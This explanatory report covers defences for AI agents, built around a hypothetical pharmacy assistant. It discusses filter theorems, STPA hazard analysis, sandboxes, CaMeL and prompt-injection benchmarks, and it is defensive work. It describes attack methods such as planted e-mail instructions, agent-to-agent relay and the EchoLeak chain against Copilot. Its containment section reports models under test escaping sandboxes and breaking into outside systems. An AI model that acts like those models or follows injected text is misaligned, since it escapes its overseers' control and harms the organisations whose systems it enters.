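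On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, but did not name the affected systems (Anthropic, 2026).

Experts have drawn different conclusions about RSA. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the official advice that the problem probably affects systems based on elliptic curves instead, and that RSA "might" be acceptable for now (Valsorda 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, says he was briefed on the discovery and advised people to assume that it affects both RSA and elliptic-curve systems (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).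 As of 5 December, no public result breaks the puzzle, but confidence in it is lower than when Ball and colleagues wrote their proof. A large quantum computer would break it in any case.

Other researchers have built time-lock puzzles from lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Ball and colleagues leave open whether their theorem would work with these puzzles. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, but reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices. It also mentions separate attacks that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Ball and colleagues do not assume that hypothesis, so its refutation does not by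 itself affect their proofs.

Two other theorems avoid time-lock puzzles by assuming that the model cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key and one-way functions exist, no efficient input filter can detect their messages. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptographers have many candidates besides RSA. A long enough shared key can hide a single message without any unproved cryptographic assumption. The proofs with weaker cryptographic assumptions have to assume more about the model's collusion with the attacker.

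### Can intelligence be separated from judgment?

Ball and colleagues use these theorems to argue more broadly that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They apply this argument to a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for "Scientist AIs", which would explain the world without pursuing goals and could check the plans of AI agents. They say that a checker weaker than the agent could miss hidden requests, and that if the checker is equally capable, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent.

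The theorems prove that some models defeat every fast filter, so no fast filter works for all models. They do not prove that the model behind a particular product is one of those models. A checker as capable as the model could still be worth having. It might be trustworthy precisely because it has no tools and pursues no goals, which would also keep it from doing the agent's job.

Anthropic's probe, which reads the main model's activations, is another reason to doubt the broad conclusion. In the main proof, the constructed model has to unlock the harmful request before obeying it, so a detector with access to the model's internals might find it there. This supports Ball and colleagues' view that access to a model's internals matters, but it doesn't imply that the model must judge itself.

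The monitor theorem shows that some safety rules can be enforced entirely from outside the model. For example, a monitor that every payment must pass through can enforce a $100 limit on refunds, whatever the model outputs. Such a limit doesn't prevent dangerous advice, because a person or system still has to judge what the words mean.

The failure of outside filters does not show that judgment built into a model would succeed. If no efficient program can detect the harm in an output, a well-meaning model reviewing it could not detect the harm either. A pharmacy could not check a dose by giving it to a patient and watching for harm, but Ball and colleagues suggest that in some situations the only way to judge an action's harm is to carry it out.

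## Deciding which safeguard must prevent which harm

A company that knows what its filter will miss still has to decide what else should prevent each harm. Safety engineers do this through hazard analysis, in which they start with the harms, work out how the product could cause them, and then choose safeguards. They can tell which harms a filter should handle only after doing this analysis.

### Accidents without broken parts

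Many older methods of hazard analysis assume that an accident starts when a part fails. Leveson also considers accidents like the Mars Polar Lander's, in which every part worked as specified, and attributes them to inadequate control over the whole system. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar case on Washington State's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The cars moved with their engines off when they were on a ferry, so the device disabled them. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived, although no part of any car had failed.

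A pharmacy's AI assistant could cause harm in the same way. The model writes an accurate message about a prescription, the filter correctly passes it, and the e-mail system sends it to an address the customer used to share with her ex-husband.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method based on this view. The analyst lists the losses and hazards, maps who controls what, looks for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, and works out what could cause each one.

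### The pharmacy's hazards and controllers

The pharmacy might begin with four hazards:

| Hazard | State to prevent | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose advice | A customer has dosing advice above the safe limit for that person | Injury or death |
| Exposed records | Someone can see another customer's records without permission | Privacy |
| Wrong refund | The pharmacy has approved a refund it does not owe | Money |
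| Delayed help | A customer with an urgent medical problem is waiting for help | Injury or death |

Leveson and Thomas recommend limiting this list, usually to no more than seven to ten hazards, and leaving out causes such as "filter failure". An analyst who names a cause this early may overlook others. Delayed help belongs on the list partly because a filter can cause it by blocking advice to someone in danger.

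Next, the analyst draws a control structure, a map of who can give commands to whom and what information comes back. A controller is any person or software that gives commands. At the pharmacy, the manager sets the filter policy, the refund limit and the pharmacists' hours. Pharmacists take over difficult conversations, and the filter blocks replies. The model advises customers and requests refunds, which the refund service pays. The refund service reports each payment back to the model, pharmacists read the logs, and the manager gets a weekly report.

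The model may fail to follow a command on the map. For example, it may discuss another customer's order even if the manager has used the system prompt to forbid it.

Drawing the map can be enough to reveal a flaw. Suppose the manager's weekly report covers only exchanges that the filter flagged. The manager then sees every false alarm but none of the missed harm, and so only has reasons to raise the threshold.

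### Four ways a command can be unsafe

The analyst then looks for circumstances in which each command would lead to a hazard. According to Leveson and Thomas, every unsafe command falls into one of four types.

| | Filter blocks a reply | Model requests a refund | Pharmacist takes over a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The filter passes a dose that is too high for the customer (overdose advice) | The model requests no refund for an order the customer has returned | Nobody takes over when a customer reports a serious reaction (delayed help) |
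| Given wrongly | The filter blocks advice to call an ambulance (delayed help) | The model requests a refund because a stranger's e-mail told it to (wrong refund) | The pharmacist takes over with the wrong customer's record open (overdose advice) |
| Wrong time or order | The filter blocks the reply after the customer has read the dose (overdose advice) | The model requests the refund before the returned order arrives (wrong refund) | The pharmacist takes over the next morning (delayed help) |
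| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Does not apply | Does not apply | The pharmacist hands the customer back to the assistant before she is safe (delayed help) |

The last row covers only actions that continue for some time, so it doesn't apply to blocks and refund requests, which are single events. None of the four hazards fits the missing refund, so none is listed beside it. Leveson and Thomas treat such a gap as a sign that the list of hazards may be incomplete. The pharmacy could add a fifth hazard, holding money it owes a customer.

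The analyst includes a row for each unsafe command, even if the product already has a safeguard against it, because STPA assumes the worst case. The refund service may have a spending limit, but somebody could set the limit too high or switch it off for maintenance.

In the last step, the analyst works out why each unsafe command might occur. Controllers act on their own picture of the situation, called a process model, which may be wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) attributes an accident like the Mars Polar Lander's to the computer's process model, which wrongly showed the spacecraft on the ground. The analyst also looks for correct commands that have no effect.

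The filter may pass an excessive dose because its training examples included no such dose, or because it does not receive the customer's medical record and so has no information about her kidney disease. It may also flag the reply correctly while other software still sends it, as happened briefly in Anthropic's 2025 prototype. A lower threshold might help with the first cause, but it cannot supply a missing medical record or repair the other software. The analyst also considers whether someone could deliberately cause each of these problems, which engineers examine more closely in threat modelling.

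### Matching constraints to safeguards

An analyst can turn each unsafe command into a safety constraint by stating what must happen instead. The pharmacy then has to find a safeguard that can enforce that constraint. The constraints below are examples, and a real analysis would produce many more.

| Safety constraint | Main safeguard | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Replies must not encourage self-harm | Filter | An output filter blocks the reply and shows a crisis line number |
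| The assistant must not open a customer's records for anyone she has not approved | Permission | The records tool opens only files that the signed-in person may see |
| The pharmacy must not refund an order that nobody has returned, or refund an order twice | Permission | The refund service checks the order record before paying |
| A stranger's e-mail must not cause a refund | Design change | The assistant that reads e-mail has no access to the refund tool |
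| Standard dosing advice must match the official leaflet | Design change | The product shows the leaflet's dosing section word for word |
| A block must not leave a customer without emergency advice | Design change | Every refusal message includes the emergency number |
| A customer who reports a serious reaction must reach a pharmacist within ten minutes, at any hour | Person | A pharmacist is on call overnight |
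| The assistant must not change a prescribed dose | Feature not offered | The assistant has no tool for editing prescriptions |

Only the self-harm constraint relies mainly on a filter, but filters can also support the other safeguards. A grounding check, for instance, could catch the assistant adding its own dosing advice below the leaflet. The ten-minute constraint depends on having enough pharmacists to answer, and no filter setting can make up for a shortage.

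Leveson and Thomas advise recording which hazard each constraint prevents. If the pharmacy later cancels the night shift to save money, anyone who checks the record will find that customers with serious reactions have lost their main safeguard.

### Removing a hazard before detecting it

Several safeguards could often enforce the same constraint. Safety engineers choose among them using a hierarchy of controls, which ranks safeguards by how effective they generally are. The US military's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, has five levels. The standard also covers hazards from AI, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for people who work in defence procurement. The pharmacy could apply each level to wrong refunds:

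| Order of preference | Approach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eliminate the hazard by choosing another design | Stop the assistant from handling refunds |
| 2 | Change the design to reduce the risk | Limit each refund to $50 |
| 3 | Add engineered features or devices | Use a filter to block suspicious e-mails |
| 4 | Add warnings | Use a filter to flag suspicious e-mails for staff |
| 5 | Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Train staff to check the day's refunds |

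A filter's place in the hierarchy depends on what happens after it flags content. It is an engineered feature if it blocks the content, because it interrupts the chain of events itself, but only a warning device if a person still has to respond to the flag.

The standard says to avoid relying on signs, procedures and training alone when a hazard could kill or severely injure someone. A notice that says "Check all doses with your pharmacist" would therefore be a poor choice as the only safeguard against a fatal dose.

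The *Hierarchy of Controls*, a workplace safety guide from the US public health agency CDC, similarly favors elimination, substitution and engineering controls because they protect workers without much human effort. According to the guide, the best engineering controls block a hazard at its source, stop users from interfering with them and do not get in the way of the work. An output filter is often a weak engineering control because it does none of these reliably. It acts after the model has written the harmful text, attackers can look for wording that gets past it, and over-blocking obstructs ordinary customers.

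Writers on AI risk have begun to use the same ranking. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) follows an international standard that puts inherently safe design first, protective devices second and information for users last. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) treats guardrails as a way to reduce the risk from hazards that developers cannot remove. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) uses the term "control-layer misplacement" for relying on checks on a running agent for protection that should come from the product's architecture or from human procedures. It argues that if an agent is poorly scoped and has broad access to tools, such checks usually cannot make it safe.

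The hierarchy shows which safeguards are generally preferable, but removing a feature has drawbacks. If the pharmacy no longer lets the assistant handle refunds, customers will wait longer for their money. If it bans all discussion of overdoses, a frightened parent may turn to a less reliable source. CDC warns that substitutes can also introduce new risks. Like Leveson, it notes that such changes may be cheapest during design.

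### Fault trees and failure mode analysis

Two older methods are more common in engineering. An analyst building a fault tree starts with one accident and works back through the failures that could combine to cause it. Suppose a fraudulent refund requires the filter to miss a malicious e-mail, the model to follow it and the refund service to skip its check. If the chances are 10 percent, 5 percent and 1 percent, and the failures are independent, the chance of a fraudulent refund is

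$$0.10\times0.05\times0.01=0.00005$$

or one in 20,000 malicious e-mails. Such figures are useful for hardware that fails at random and at known rates. Leveson and Thomas object that software and people do not fail in this way. A fault in the refund service's check may affect every e-mail of a certain kind.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts or steps of a system. The analyst lists how each could fail and scores the failure from 1 to 10 for severity ($S$), likelihood of occurrence ($O$) and difficulty of detection ($D$). Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number:

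$$\mathrm{RPN}=S\times O\times D$$

A rare fatal dose might score $10\times2\times3=60$, and a frequent delay in paying refunds might score $3\times7\times3=63$. A team that ranked risks strictly by score would fix the refund delay first. FMEA covers the failures of individual parts thoroughly, but it can miss accidents like the one on the ferries, where no part had failed.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, along with many others, and took less time and money. They developed and teach the method, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

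### What analysts have found in AI products

In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image product. They interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate text-to-image models and held workshops with 15 artists. They assumed a typical design, in which one filter checks the user's prompt and another checks the finished image.

With FMEA, they identified 14 ways the model and filters could fail. For example, a prompt filter might miss Arabic written in Latin letters. With STPA, they identified 16 unsafe control actions, including some by the people who build the filters. A team might finish a new filter too late for the product's launch, or design one that blocks most of what users want. They also found a missing feedback loop. The team adjusting the image model never saw the output filter's results, so the model could keep producing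 images that the filter had to block without the team knowing.

Rismani and colleagues judged whether a finding was new by comparing it with published research and media reports. This can show that a problem has received little attention, but not that it occurs in practice. The same researcher also led both analyses, so comparing them does not fully separate the effects of the methods from those of the person using them.

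In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) later applied STPA to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They reconstructed a typical setup from companies' public documents. They combined STPA with two related methods, one for finding gaps in published plans and another for studying how ordinary variations in work can add up to an accident.

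The STPA analysis identified a risk that safety staff would correctly order an agent to stop, but only after it had done harm, because an alert arrived late or the order needed approval. The review of published plans found a named role with authority to expand an agent's use, but none with authority to reduce it. The study of ordinary work suggested that several safeguards could weaken together. Staff might remove monitoring rules that never catch anything and grant more exceptions to permissions, while the same number of reviewers had more code to check. Each decision could be reasonable on its own, and no one might notice the combined effect.

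Carlucci and colleagues argue that tests of the model alone would not have revealed these problems, which seems right because most of them concern people and procedures. But the researchers had no operational data and say they have not confirmed that the problems occur. They also dropped two candidate findings, one of which proved unrealistic under the safeguards they had assumed.

AI models can also help carry out hazard analysis, but using them creates new hazards. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built an AI-assisted STPA tool and applied STPA to the tool itself. They found that it might send out a report with unresolved errors, fail to log a call to the model, or let a tampered system description steer the analysis. From such hazards they derived eight principles for running the tool, in addition to 21 for the analyses it writes, and tied each principle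 to a specific software check.

They then had AI models analyse the tool's design. Two leading models recovered 18 of the 21 principles for writing analyses and all eight for running the tool, while two weaker models recovered 12 of the first set and three of the second. A program counted a principle as recovered when matching phrases appeared in the analysis, and its results agreed only modestly with an AI judge's. The models also had the principles in their instructions, so the matches do not prove that they found them independently. In a separate comparison, however, models with no principles in their instructions raised the most hazards specific to AI tools. An apparent jump to full coverage in an early run disappeared when the team repeated the test with the models' randomness fixed.

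There is firmer evidence that the principles changed how the tool behaved. On a 20-item adversarial test, the 21 principles raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not raise it.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) also concludes that STPA can identify causes of harm that less structured methods may miss. These studies make a good case that STPA produces useful questions about AI products, but none of them measured whether a product caused less harm after its developers answered those questions.

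### Cost, judgment and changing models

Rismani's lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, which covered only part of the product's development or use. Mylius cites a larger pilot at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects that would probably have been behind at least four fewer major incidents had they been found earlier. A small pharmacy could not spare two engineers for that long, but it could start by analyzing refunds and dosing advice.

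The results also depend on the analyst. Rismani and colleagues warn that a false assumption in the map of the system will carry through the rest of the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different maps and find different hazards, but they think the method's advantage is that others can inspect those judgments. Two people at the pharmacy, preferably including a pharmacist, could work separately and compare their lists. An AI model could suggest additions, but its list may be incomplete, given the gap between the stronger and weaker models in Tetteh's test.

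STPA also gives no probabilities, and *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) notes that the method does not focus on how likely a risk is. The pharmacy still has to decide which constraint to pay for first. It could use the risk matrix in *MIL-STD-882E*, which rates each hazard by its severity and probability. The matrix is coarse, since an "improbable" death and a "frequent" negligible loss both count as medium risks. The standard generally takes "improbable" to mean less than one in a million, but that threshold means little without a unit. At a rate of one fatal error per million exchanges, the pharmacy's assistant would cause a death about every ten days.

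Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings because, without operational data, any numbers would look more reliable than they were. The pharmacy can estimate some risks better because it can count its own refunds and complaints. It will have much less data on rare events such as deaths.

The remaining difficulty is that the model's behaviour is learned and can change. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to systems that learn by trial and error, points out that the method's steps map clearly onto engineered parts but need reinterpretation for learned behaviour. An engineer can't read a language model's rule for requesting refunds the way they can read a brake controller's rule. Carlucci and colleagues add that a new model can arrive overnight while the monitoring is still set for the old one.

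A model update weakens some parts of an analysis more than others. The pharmacy must not give customers excessive doses whichever model it uses, so its hazards and most of its constraints will still apply. Its list of unsafe commands should still apply too, because it already includes the possibility of the model requesting a wrong refund. The causes of those commands and how well the filter catches them can change, so the pharmacy should review both with each new version. The refund service's check of the order record needs less attention, because it works the same way whatever the model requests.

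## Limiting what the AI can do

Limits on an agent's actions apply to what the agent tries to do, whatever text led to the attempt. For example, a refund request sent to a pharmacy's payment software contains only an order number, an amount and a card. Ordinary code can compare each of these with the order record, whereas a filter would have to recognise a fraudulent e-mail however it was worded.

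### Why prompt injection may never have a complete fix

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued for such limits in December 2025 by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a box meant for something else, such as a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Even with a fix available, the attacks continued for years. People first described them in the 1990s, and they peaked around 2010.

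Developers can't do the same for a language model, because nothing inside it separates instructions from data. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but David C argues that a language model will always be vulnerable to it. Training the model, detecting attacks and marking outside text as data can all make a successful attack less likely, but none of them can rule one out, so designers also have to limit the harm a successful attack can do. If a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the task.

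This is a judgement about how models work, not a proof, but test results support it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model. Attackers who adapted their prompt injections succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. The paper also describes a study of twelve published defences, most of which had originally let almost no attacks through. Attackers who could study each defence and adapt to it got past most of the twelve more than 90 percent of the time.

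David C advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which an attacker can directly use every tool available to the model. At the pharmacy, a stranger who knows the e-mail address could then open order records and issue refunds.

### Least privilege and sandboxes

The simplest way to reduce the worst-case harm is to give the model fewer powers. Least privilege means giving a component only the access and powers its task requires. If the pharmacy's records tool can open any of 200,000 customers' files, one successful prompt injection could expose any of them. Giving each conversation a temporary key that opens only the signed-in customer's file would limit the same attack to that file.

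David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who writes to the pharmacy may ask for a refund but may not issue one, so an assistant reading the stranger's e-mail should only be able to pass on the request. The drawback is that the assistant can no longer settle a refund by e-mail without help from a person or another program.

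An agent that writes and runs code needs a different kind of limit, such as a sandbox, because code can do far more than a short list of tools. A sandbox is an isolated environment, often a virtual computer in a data centre, from which a program can reach other systems only through permitted connections. If the pharmacy's assistant uses code to analyse a supplier's spreadsheet, it could do so in a sandbox with no internet connection and no customer records. Even if the assistant then followed malicious instructions in the spreadsheet, it would have access to little sensitive data and no way to send it out.

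Containment can fail too. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI models under test in July 2026 reached the internet by exploiting flaws in a software-download service that their sandboxes could contact. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that got into the real systems of three organisations during tests, after a configuration error left an internet connection open.

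### Checks before a tool runs

Even an agent with few tools can misuse one of them, so the product should also check each request before the tool runs. Ordinary code with fixed rules is better for this than another language model, which might be vulnerable to the same attack. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that even if a model denies 99 percent of forbidden requests, attackers can exploit the remaining 1 percent.

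The pharmacy's refund service could check the order record for a return and an earlier refund, and also refuse any amount above $50 or what the customer paid, whichever is lower. It would also need a daily limit, because twenty fraudulent refunds of $50 cost as much as one of $1,000. If the pharmacy also restricted the refund tool to accept only an order number and always pay the card used for the order, no prompt injection could send the money to another card.

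Since the 1970s, security engineers have required that every action pass through such a checkpoint, that attackers be unable to alter it, and that it be small enough for people to verify. The theorem about monitors also depends on complete coverage, which is hard to achieve for an agent that uses a web browser as a person would. A rule about mouse clicks is of little use, since one click may pay a refund and the next may close a window. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the requests the browser sends to websites, which show more clearly what each action will do.

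### Human approval

Records can't settle every case. If a customer says that a bottle arrived broken, for example, someone has to decide whether to believe her. The product can hold such a refund until a support worker approves it.

Approval is most useful for actions that are rare and consequential. Suppose the assistant requests 400 refunds a day, of which 40 are for more than $50. If a support worker spends a minute on each request, checking all of them takes six hours and 40 minutes, while checking only the large ones takes 40 minutes. Checking every request may also be less safe than it sounds, because after hundreds of correct requests in a row, people tend to approve the next one without much thought, a problem known as approval fatigue.

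Attackers can also try to deceive the worker who approves refunds. A prompt injection may have shaped the model's explanation of why a refund is due, so the pharmacy's approval screen should instead show the order record, the amount and the customer's original message.

### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

Refunds are fairly easy to check because the right amount and card are already on file, but other tasks have no such record. For example, if a support worker asks the assistant to forward a supplier's delivery notes to a colleague, the colleague's address should come from the worker or the staff directory, never from the notes. To enforce that rule, the software has to track where each piece of data came from.

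CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. It divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs code one step at a time. Suppose a support worker tells the assistant to handle the refund request in a customer's latest e-mail.

1. The planning model receives the worker's instruction and a description of the available tools, but not the e-mail. It writes a short program:

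```
email  = read_latest_email(customer)
number = ask_quarantined_model("Which order is this about?", email)
order  = look_up_order(number)
pay_refund(order.number, order.price, order.card)
```

2. The interpreter starts to run the program. When it fetches the e-mail, it labels the text as coming from an outside sender.

3. The quarantined model reads the e-mail and returns an order number. This model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the e-mail might make it return the wrong number but can't make it pay anyone. The interpreter gives the number the same label as the e-mail.

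4. Before the refund tool runs, the interpreter applies a policy. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of CaMeL, each policy is a short piece of code that examines the tool request and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. The pharmacy's policy could contain the refund rules above and also require the card to come from the order record.

The design has different effects on different attacks:

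| What the attacker wants | What happens |
|---|---|
| The assistant sends out customer records | The program has no such step, and the e-mail cannot add one because the planning model never reads it |
| The refund goes to the attacker's card | The program takes the card from the order record; if it took the card from the e-mail, the label would reveal this and the policy would refuse |
| The pharmacy refunds goods that nobody returned | The policy checks the order record and refuses |
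| The support worker believes a false story | CaMeL does not prevent this |

The order record needs careful labeling. It belongs to the pharmacy, but the program selected it using a number from an outsider's e-mail, so the outsider has influenced everything in it. A policy that blocked all such influence would block every refund requested by e-mail, so the pharmacy has to decide how much to allow. It might let the sender choose the order if the sender's address matches the customer's, but not let the sender supply the card for the refund.

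*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agents, describes a similar case in which a model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted e-mail. The address keeps its label until the policy check, so the policy can block anything from being sent there. Policies can also protect secrets, for instance by allowing a confidential message to go only to people on an approved list.

CaMeL treats whoever gives the instruction as trusted. This is reasonable when that person is a support worker, but a customer who gives instructions directly may be a fraudster. Checks against the order record still work when the customer is dishonest. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the first request as one of three gaps in the design, along with manipulated outputs and side channels, which are indirect clues to secret data, such as how long a program takes to run.

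For refunds alone, the pharmacy could get most of this protection from the narrow refund tool, which is much simpler to build than CaMeL. CaMeL is more useful for an assistant with varied tasks, where nobody can list the right recipients and amounts in advance.

### How well these designs work in tests

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases in which the material the agent reads contains a prompt injection. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL processed and wrote nearly three times as much text as the undefended agent.

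Losing about seven tasks in 97 seems a small loss, but AgentDojo's attacks predate the defences. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for the security company LaunchSafe, therefore tried an attack designed with a specific defence in mind. That defence, Progent, checks each tool request against a set of permissions. A language model can update these permissions during a task, and the attack targeted that model.

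| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adapted attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adapted attack, although the attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording they chose to mislead the permissions model also made the agent less likely to obey the attack. They tried only one adapted attack, on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one of the three settings, no attack worked even without a defence. In the other two, Progent reduced the success rate of the standard attack from about 39 to about 6 percent. The defence also required about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task. LaunchSafe builds security tools on this approach, so it has an interest in the result.

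*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences on tasks in which the right next step depends on what the agent reads along the way. Progent stopped nearly all attacks that tried to switch the agent to a forbidden tool, but it did little against attacks that kept the same tool and changed a value or fact the agent relied on. Agents using Progent also completed fewer than 30 percent of tasks when there was no attack. Agents using another defence, Task Shield, took about three times as long as undefended agents.

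CaMeL was not one of the eight, and the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so a current product might lose fewer tasks. The pattern is still plausible. If a customer's e-mail falsely claims that a bottle arrived broken, a refund is the right response to that claim, so a check on the tool would find no reason to block it. *AgentDyn* (2026), another benchmark with more realistic tasks, found that nearly all defences with near-perfect scores on older benchmarks performed poorly on it.

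### When agents give each other instructions

The pharmacy could give the refund tool to a second assistant instead of the one that reads e-mail. This protects the money only if the first assistant can't pass a stranger's instructions to the second. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the danger remains even if both assistants use CaMeL.

The problem arises because each agent treats the agent that calls it as its user. Suppose the e-mail assistant sends the refund assistant a message containing "Deal with this request" and the text of the e-mail. The refund assistant's planning model then treats the stranger's words as part of a trusted instruction. In one test, text hidden in a database led a group of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send job applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers also proved that, under mild assumptions, the guarantee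 fails in any such group of two or more agents if one of them uses a tool that returns untrusted data.

Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and data, which that model never sees. The interpreter blocks a call if any part of the instructions came from a tool's output.

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

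| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies, so these results come entirely from separating instructions from data. Two older models account for most of the average. Flash Lite's low figure probably reflects limited ability more than caution, since it completed only about 28 percent of ordinary tasks.

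On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

The design kept GPT-5.5 from completing a good many tasks and stopped no attacks, because none had succeeded without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the model may still be vulnerable to stronger attacks that adapt to it, and they cite a large study in which some attacks succeeded against every leading model tested. Ilia Shumailov, a member of the team, also helped design CaMeL. A company using one of the strongest models has to decide whether a structural guarantee is worth the lost tasks. That depends on what its tools can do, and the guarantee is easier to justify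 for a payment tool than for one that looks up opening hours.

### The work of writing policies

Someone has to decide in advance what an agent may do. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with setting app permissions on a phone. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list once all the permissions it needs. A general-purpose agent may get a different task every minute. If a programmer asks the agent to comment on one item in a list of software problems, it needs permission only to open that item and write in the comment box. If she then asks for a summary, it should lose the permission to write. No developer can prepare a list for every request, and a model that writes the list from the request can make mistakes.

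The pharmacy has an easier job because its assistant does only a few kinds of task, so its staff could write rules for refunds, records and e-mail by hand. They would still have to update the rules whenever a tool or a returns policy changed.

CaMeL's policies also apply to one tool request at a time. *CaMeLoT* notes that these policies can't naturally express a rule that something must eventually happen. The pharmacy's policies could therefore stop a wrong refund, but they could not ensure that a customer who reports a serious reaction ever hears from a pharmacist.

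The labels can be wrong too. If a support worker copies a paragraph from a stranger's e-mail into an instruction, the software will label it as the worker's own words. Narisetty and colleagues report that FIDES, another system that tracks data, treats anything without a label as trusted. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted would be safer, but the system would then refuse more legitimate work.

The loss of flexibility is harder to avoid with better engineering. Many useful instructions, such as "If this e-mail is a meeting request, add it to my calendar," tell an agent to act on what it reads. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 published defences and judged that 34 could not support such tasks. Ten of the 41 relied on people to write policies or give permission, which brings back approval fatigue. Narisetty and colleagues consider these tasks the deepest open problem in the field.

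### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found a flaw they named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams. If an outsider sent an employee an e-mail and the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot's answer could leak private information to the outsider, even if the employee didn't click on anything.

Microsoft had several layers of protection against this, but *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) identifies three that a single e-mail could get past. They were a classifier that looked for prompt injections in incoming material, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's replies, and a content security policy that restricted the websites from which the user's browser could load material.

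Each layer had its own weakness, so this was not a common-cause failure, but the researchers spent about three months studying Copilot and could work on one layer at a time. Multiplying the layers' failure rates would have led Microsoft to greatly underestimate the risk from such an attacker.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a database run by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April but found more problems in May. It finished fixing the flaw on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. Aim published its findings in June.

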